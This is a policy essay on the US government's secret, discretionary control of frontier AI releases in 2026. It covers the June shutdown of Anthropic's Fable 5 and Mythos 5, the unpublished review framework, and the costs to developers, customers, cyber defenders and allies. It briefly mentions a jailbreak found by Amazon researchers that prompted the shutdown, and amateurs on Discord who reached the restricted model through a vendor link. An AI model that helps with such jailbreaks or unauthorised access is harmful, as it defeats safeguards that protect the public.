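In June, even the largest developers were unsure what the policy was. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described uncertainty as a central concern for the industry, because without clear rules companies have to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include some of the leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". But industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for one in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble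 to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. One adviser to the big laboratories said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Uncertainty lasts longer when companies are afraid to ask what the policy is.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the result was "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt companies' earnings. Khan had reason to criticize the administration, and the freeze ended within two weeks.

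OpenAI went along with the restrictions on GPT-5.6, saying that cooperating was the best way to get wider access later. But it also said it didn't believe this kind of government access process should become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This is compatible with the company's request for defined criteria and timelines. It objected to officials choosing its customers, and a published framework could still allow that, though it would at least set out how they chose and for how long.

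Three of the large developers had commented on a draft of the August framework, which gave them a procedure to plan around and a new burden. Nolan points out that the reported limits on access during the review seem to apply to a company's own staff. A developer that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments could lose much of that help for up to a month. It can't finish the review earlier because officials want models that are almost ready to launch. The briefing was useful because a developer that knows this can schedule other work for that month.

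### Smaller developers and open-weight models

Semafor reported in September that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its preview. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories "while everyone else works blind". However, Forlini's account of the 4 August meeting mentions various smaller companies, so the exclusion was not complete.

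Unpredictability does little immediate harm to most small developers. The framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, so a company fine-tuning a small model for dentists doesn't need to know how the NSA scores a model's hacking ability. The harm is greater for a company that hopes to reach the frontier in a year or two. Its investors will want to know how long a review could delay its first sales, and the company can't tell them what would trigger a review or what would happen after day 30.

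Open-weight developers have a different complaint. According to Nolan, some people think the exemption helps them catch up by giving them fewer obligations than the leaders, while others think it could push customers toward closed models that look "government-approved". Nobody has measured either effect. The framework's secrecy probably weakens the second, because a bank that wants an approved model can't look up what approval means or which models have it. But the bank might well assume that a model from a company taking part in the framework is safer.

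Under case-by-case decisions, an order to a developer that offers its models for download would have to come before release. That would be an especially bad time, because the developer would probably have spent nearly all the money for the model and earned nothing from it. These developers' customers, however, get more certainty than any other developer's customers. A company that has downloaded a model and runs it on its own servers can't lose it overnight the way Anthropic's customers lost theirs in June.

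### What customers lost in June

The June ban on foreign users also covered Anthropic employees who weren't citizens, so the company switched both models off for everyone. It apologised to customers and called the matter a misunderstanding, according to Fortune (2026). Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had an alternative.

Customers were also lucky with the timing. Fable 5 had gone on sale on 9 June, three days earlier, so few companies could have rebuilt a product around it. The same order six months later would have done far more damage. The Defense Department's experience gives some idea of how long a large customer needs to change models. It had broken with Anthropic over a separate dispute about three months before the shutdown. In mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026)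 reported that week, which left up to a third still to move.

Companies still had a legal problem after they got the model back. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned them that an export-controlled model might be embedded in their internal tools and autonomous agents, and that letting a foreign employee use it, even indirectly, could count as an export. A company with engineers from several countries would have to find every program that sends data to the restricted model and check who can use each one. The firm expected the same duties to apply to any future frontier model that officials considered a security concern.

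Such an order is a greater risk for foreign customers than for American ones. An industry source told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. The administration was then running a programme to promote AI exports. The source was anonymous and spoke for companies that wanted the controls lifted, and the warning is a prediction with no lost contracts to support it.

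Customers can insure themselves against a shutdown by paying for a backup. Suppose it costs a company $200,000 a year to keep a second supplier's model ready, and each day without a model costs $50,000. A 19-day outage like June's would cost $950,000, so the backup pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is above about 21 per cent a year. If the company knew that older models would always stay available, or that a withdrawal could last no more than five days without a review, it could often skip the backup. Officials could promise either without warning attackers that they were about to withdraw a dangerous model.

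### The cost to Anthropic

There seems to be no public figure for customers' losses, and the best estimate of Anthropic's losses is a forecast. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares the company's predictions from before the shutdown with new ones made on 18 June, while the models were still off.

| Forecast | Before the shutdown | During the shutdown |
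|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low end of the range | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing on the stock market by 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |

The forecaster attributed the rise in the median value to SpaceX's successful listing. Expected revenue didn't change, partly because Anthropic's coding product ran on models the order didn't affect. The shutdown mainly made very bad outcomes more likely. After the order was lifted, the low end of the range recovered only partly, to about $720 billion, because investors now knew the government could shut down the company's best product. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecaster's median date.

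The company's later sales don't show clear damage either. Its revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slow growth on unpopular models, a strong competitor and Fable's data-retention terms, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip, but doesn't list the shutdown. However, Fable 5 came back on the first day of that quarter, so any sales lost during the shutdown would be in the previous quarter's figures.

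### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must disclose their risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists the return of export controls as a risk and also cites the White House framework for reviewing models before release. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the filing warns that officials might apply rules to Anthropic selectively. Anthropic had seen a draft of the framework, but its lawyers evidently still didn't think they could predict what the government would do.

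Some of the filing's strongest language is about a dispute over military use, not the June controls. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow every lawful military use, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said in an earlier version of the prospectus that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from those events, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, adds that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts, but that warning is also about the Pentagon. Anthropic was less specific about the June controls, saying that similar actions could happen again and could harm its reputation.

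Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so lawyers include almost any risk, and Anthropic's run to about 94 pages. They are good evidence that the company considers the risk real, but it is hard to judge from them how large the risk is.

Anthropic wrote that regulators had used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" received, and might do so again (quoted at greater length in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). If officials can respond to a disclosure however they like, developers have a reason to disclose less. A published rule on how officials will respond to reported problems would make developers less afraid to disclose them, and might offer more lenient treatment to companies that report their own.

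### Why vague standards change what companies do

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, examined how people respond when they can't tell exactly what the law requires. People may take too much care, because doing a little more than the law probably demands lowers their chance of punishment. They may also take too little, because they might escape punishment anyway. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how wide the uncertainty is.

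Suppose a developer can choose light safety testing for $2 million, standard testing for $5 million or heavy testing for $9 million. If officials then find the testing inadequate, the resulting delay costs the developer $20 million. For each level of testing, the table gives the chance of such a finding, followed by the total expected cost.

| Testing | Clear rule | Slightly vague rule | Very vague rule |
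|---|---|---|---|
| Light ($2 million) | 100%, $22 million | 95%, $21 million | 60%, $14 million |
| Standard ($5 million) | 0%, $5 million | 50%, $15 million | 50%, $15 million |
| Heavy ($9 million) | 0%, $9 million | 5%, $10 million | 40%, $17 million |

Under the clear rule, the developer does the standard testing that officials want. If the rule is slightly vague, the developer pays for heavy testing as a precaution, which some people who worry about AI would welcome. If the rule is very vague, extra testing hardly improves the developer's chances, so it does as little testing as possible. Its expected cost is then nearly three times what it would be under the clear rule, and the public gets less testing.

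A government could correct this by making failure more expensive. If the delay cost $35 million, the developer would go back to standard testing even under the very vague rule. However, its expected total cost would be $22.5 million, compared with $5 million for the same testing under a clear rule.

The example also suggests why big companies ask for rules. The developer would pay $9 million under a clear rule that required heavy testing, but expects to pay $10 million under a more lenient rule that is slightly vague. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations often accept less favorable rules if they are clear. They reason that when uncertainty grows, a company that has already chosen its best level of effort gains little by adjusting it, but loses a lot from the greater chance of trouble.

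Uncertainty doesn't always hurt companies. According to a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), the effect depends on the source of the uncertainty and on how enforcement works. Uncertainty hurts when enforcement is targeted, meaning that companies which stray further from the law are more likely to face action. A review process that concentrates on the most worrying models would be targeted in this way. The situation Anthropic describes in its filing, in which officials single out companies for their politics, would be worse for safety because more testing would give companies little protection, much as in the last column of the table.

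### What discretion does better than a rule

Discretion had advantages in June. Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak that prompted the directive, according to Anthropic's statement, carried by MLex (2026). A rule that covered only a pre-release score on a hacking test would not have covered a weakness found after release. The Commerce Department lifted the directive 18 days later, and Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. By comparison, BIS took a year to correct its published limits on AI chips.

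Discretion doesn't guarantee speed, though, since officials also had it over Nvidia's H20 chip and took sixteen months to use it. The June episode might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if both sides had known what the government wanted. FutureSearch reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said the problem was easy to resolve and Anthropic had "refused to fix" it. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. A written demand with a deadline would have shown which of them was right. The government could have sent it to Anthropic alone, so it would not have helped attackers.

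When a developer designs a model to stay under a fixed threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips, customers get a worse product and the public gets no review. Letting officials decide case by case avoids this only if developers can't predict their decisions, and then developers face the problem of vague standards.

### Does secrecy favor incumbents?

Published rules can also favor incumbents. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Large companies can also help to write the rules. Lansing suspects Anthropic of this and cites a Politico report that the company has been quietly promoting its own bill in Congress, under which the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. But in its share filing, Anthropic warns investors that the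 rules it supports would apply to it and could slow its growth relative to competitors. Both points can be true, because a rule that costs Anthropic money could put a smaller company out of business.

Legislators can limit this harm by exempting small companies, as California did when it reserved the heavier duties in SB 53 for developers with large revenues. A secret framework might contain a similar exemption, but start-ups couldn't rely on it because they couldn't read the framework.

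Companies subject to a secret rule still have to pay for compliance, and they also have to pay to find out what the rule requires. Anyone can hire a lawyer to read a published rule, but learning about an unpublished one takes contacts in Washington, which large companies already have. To that extent, the coalition's argument is sound. When a rule is secret, outsiders also can't tell whether the companies that commented on the draft changed it in their own favor.

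So far, however, the government's interventions have hurt incumbents most. The models it withdrew or delayed in June belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, while companies with weaker models could keep selling them. If the leaked account is right, the framework still puts nearly all its direct burden on the leaders. There is no public evidence that smaller developers have lost customers, investment or launch dates because of the secrecy, and the framework is only four months old. The advantage may also depend less on size than on good relations with officials. Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies in the world, told investors that it could face enforcement that rivals in a similar position would not.

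The few companies about to reach the frontier are the most likely to suffer. The government could remove much of their disadvantage without publishing anything, by giving the seven-page framework to any serious developer who asked for it. A newcomer would then have the same text as Google, although Google would still have had the chance to comment on it first.

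## What predictability is worth to defenders and allied governments

A model that finds software flaws creates work for many defenders who never use it, because somebody has to patch each flaw and everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. Six weeks after Project Glasswing began, the security newsletter Risky Business reported Anthropic's count of 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity, at least provisionally. It had confirmed more than 1,500 of these, and almost 100 had patches.

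### What defenders have to schedule

A software vendor needs engineers free when vulnerability reports arrive, while a hospital mostly needs to know when its vendors will send patches. The hospital can't restart a scanner in the middle of a working day, may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve a patch for a medical device, and probably sets its budget once a year.

The model may be a small part of that budget, since overtime and test equipment could easily cost more. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its newest model of this kind, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, a program of ten million tokens costs $80 to read once and $8,000 to read a hundred times, not counting the charge for the model's answers.

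Anthropic's count works out to about 23 suspected flaws per project. If each took three hours to check and fix, a project would need 69 hours of work. A volunteer maintainer with six free hours a week would take eleven and a half weeks. With some notice, the volunteer might recruit two people with the same hours free, and the three would finish in under four weeks. A security company with ten engineers could do the work in a day without notice. Notice would therefore shorten the exposure of the volunteer's users by more than seven weeks, but that of the company's customers by a few hours at most.

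The volunteer can benefit without access to the model, just by knowing roughly when other people will start running it on the code. But a rival state with a stock of unpatched flaws would like to know that too. A published rule could help defenders without revealing the date. If the government promised selected vendors a covered model at least 60 days before the public got it, a hospital could write a plan that starts when the developer announces the model, which is also when attackers would hear about it.

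Large firms gain less from such a rule because they would be among the first to get access anyway. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks used private access to patch their software, and suggest that defenders might have needed only a few weeks' lead. That is most plausible for companies that control their own code, since a hospital can't install a patch until its vendor has finished writing it.

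The June order created a clearinghouse in which AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure are supposed to find and patch flaws together, and which could also warn smaller defenders. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would be an obvious choice to pass those warnings to hospitals and utilities, but it has lost a third of its staff under this administration, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The White House has also proposed cutting the agency's budget by $700 million.

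### Who gets a model first

An organisation that wanted Anthropic's strongest hacking model in 2026 had to keep up with frequent changes in who could have it.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the newest Mythos model |
|---|---|
| April | Roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic had chosen |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 12 June | Nobody, though some partners kept the older Mythos Preview |
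| 26 June | More than 100 American institutions that the Commerce Department had approved |
| 1 September | A limited set of American organisations |
| 9 November | Organisations whose applications Anthropic accepts |

Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose the 150 partners because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce model, since one fix in widely used software protects everyone who runs it, but it rules out nearly every hospital. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

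The government gave less explanation for its list. The Commerce Department did not publish its criteria, according to the trade news site GovConWire. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached the list to a letter to Anthropic and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them to Fortune (2026) as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

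De Mooy warned in August that without published criteria, researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate for a place. The Center for American Progress described a worse hypothetical, in which officials secretly made the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and left out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has produced evidence of anything like that. Published criteria would at least give rejected applicants a standard to cite in an appeal.

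According to Semafor, American officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecoms company. If there is a rule about Chinese owners or suppliers, publishing it would let such a company check whether it is excluded before applying, and Beijing would learn little that it doesn't already assume.

Other refusals are harder to interpret. Leicht wrote in August that Anthropic had wanted to widen Glasswing and "was stopped", while Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that officials gave a shortage of computing capacity as one important reason. An applicant can improve its security if that is the obstacle, or budget for next year if computing capacity is short, but it can't do either with confidence if it doesn't know why it is waiting.

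### Defensive work during the June shutdown

The order of 12 June took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so defenders who were using Mythos 5 had no chance to finish a search or save their work.

Some users kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which relays a Bloomberg report, names two of them, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been about to join Glasswing but learned that it no longer could. Anthropic didn't explain how it decided who kept access. The Next Web concludes that the pattern followed nationality rather than merit, which fits these three cases, but they are very few out of about 200.

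The approvals of 26 June covered the foreign employees of approved organisations, so a French engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 while a French hospital could not. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but when Anthropic announced this, its international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

The harm from the interruption is hard to estimate. Axios wrote that the loss "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities but gave no measure. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had been telling operators of industrial equipment that they didn't need Mythos. They are probably right about many of these operators. A factory that hasn't yet patched the flaws it knows about loses little by waiting two weeks for a tool that finds new ones. A vendor halfway through searching its own code loses more, although it could have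 continued with a weaker model such as Opus 4.8.

The way the shutdown ended also affected defenders. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Its new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Defenders who aren't on the early-access list therefore still lack part of the model's ability after general release. The list gives its members both a head start and continued access to that ability, and the continued access may matter for longer.

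Since November, organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research, such as hospitals, have been able to apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes. The government offers no comparable application form. But a developer's criteria don't bind officials, who had already stopped Anthropic from widening access once. Anthropic asked for "a durable, transparent process" that would give defenders certainty about access, though both it and its customers have a commercial interest in such a process.

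### What allies were told in June

The June directive applied to every foreign national, whether from China or Canada, although many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Just Security cites Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who found the directive's scope baffling when the same administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the failure to separate allies from adversaries the order's most significant feature.

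Three days later, the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, country representatives discussed wider access with Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They talked about a "trusted partners" scheme that could include countries or companies. A White House official would say only that the president's team had an open line of communication with allies. Supporters of the scheme described it to The National (2026) as a way to stay ahead of China.

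President Emmanuel Macron of France expected progress on broadening access to American AI within weeks. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reports that he argued wider access was in Washington's own interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. But the leaders promised no access in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked a group of cyber experts to share more information and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another.

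Nine days after the summit, the Commerce Department approved its list of American institutions. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify under the White House framework. The European Union declined to comment to Axios and Britain did not respond, so either may have known more than it said.

### Britain's testers

AISI, the British testing institute, relies on developers to share their models voluntarily. It tested Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

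Anthropic gave no reason, so others guessed. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thought Washington had come to see its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". An American lawyer blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. But AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Mythos 5.1 might have been a one-off.

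Politico reported the reason on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is true, the guesses earlier that month suggest that nobody had told the British.

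Less than three weeks later, the administration reversed itself and again allowed developers to share models with AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the two companies did not immediately comment. Two days afterward, Conner was still asking whether the framework itself rules out sharing with foreign governments, so Britain had regained access but had no rule it could rely on.

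Publishing a rule that American agencies review models first would have revealed to an adversary only that AISI gets them later. AISI could have used the rule to book staff and computers. For example, if the American review took 30 days and AISI needed 14, a developer would have to finish the model 44 days before launch or arrange for the reviews to overlap.

American and British banks run much of the same software, so when an American vendor fixes a flaw, banks in both countries get the patch, and so do attackers. A British bank is then safe only if it installs the patch promptly, and it will be slower to do so if nobody warned it that a large batch of patches was coming.

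### What allies said and what they did

Some allied reactions were statements of opinion or intent. Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" and said France would increase funding for its own AI industry as insurance, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). But he called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger of such models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly.

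Canada's most prominent comment at the summit came from Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and wanted democracies to produce the second most capable AI as well as the first. Japan's prime minister attended the leaders' lunch with AI executives, but neither Newsday nor Stargardter quotes a Japanese official on the order.

Allied governments made fewer decisions. The Commission proposed its laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies before the order, so the order can't have caused them. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, but still lacked Mythos 5.1. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI and to explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The agreement brings their institutes closer together but doesn't give either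 of them a model to test. Britain was also preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to Butcher (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026), though this is not yet policy.

None of this commits an allied government to replacing an American model. Stratfor, a geopolitical forecasting company, predicted in June that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. The prediction is plausible, because Washington can't switch off an open-weight model that has been downloaded, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But an ally that distrusts American control may distrust Chinese software more.

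### Briefing allies and defenders privately

Each extra organisation that knows the rules is another target for spies. A government that accepts that predictability is useful could therefore brief allies and selected defenders in private and publish nothing.

The argument for private assurances is strong for allied governments, because they are few and many already exchange secrets with Washington. Macron asked at the summit for a smooth relationship between government agencies, which doesn't require publication. One call to AISI in August could have prevented most of September's confusion. But officials can withdraw a private assurance without anyone noticing, and the ally can't pass it on to its own hospitals and banks.

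Private briefings suit defenders much less well. A large bank has staff with security clearances, but a volunteer maintainer may live anywhere, may work under a pseudonym, and has no employer to vouch for them. There are also far too many defenders to brief privately. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, briefing all of the roughly 200 Glasswing partners would reach at most about one defender in a thousand.

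A secret is also more likely to leak as more organisations share it. Suppose a capable state has a 1 per cent chance per year of getting the secret from any one organisation, by hacking, bribery or luck, and that these chances are independent. The table shows the chance that the state has the secret by the end of the period.

| Organisations briefed | One month | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
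| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 8% | 63% | 95% |
| 200 | 15% | 87% | Over 99% |

The 1 per cent is only an illustration. A spy agency would start with the weakest organisation, so the real odds of keeping a secret are worse. Organisations with a common supplier might also be compromised together, which would leave fewer separate chances of a leak than the table assumes. Even with these caveats, a hundred organisations could probably keep a handover date secret for a month, but probably not a review procedure for three years. The procedure is also the part that is least useful to an adversary.

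Events in 2026 also suggest that confidential release rules would be hard to keep secret. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of enthusiasts on the chat service Discord got into the restricted Mythos on the day of its debut, and that one of them had a connection to an outside vendor of Anthropic's. They were amateurs, and a model's login is presumably better guarded than a memo about how reviews work. Semafor published parts of Lutnick's letter on the evening he sent it. In August, three people familiar with the White House discussions told Axios about the plan to keep the framework private. However, Axios and Semafor did not print the names on Lutnick's list, so those stayed private longer than the rest of the letter's contents that were reported.

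Linux distributors, which package the free operating system for users, have combined private warnings with public rules for years. They share news of unpatched flaws on a closed mailing list so they can all have fixes ready on the same day. The list's rules are public, so distributors outside it can see how to join, and anyone can see that a flaw may stay secret there for at most 14 days. If the list had 30 members and the same 1 per cent applied, a capable state would have about a 1 per cent chance of learning of a flaw in that time.
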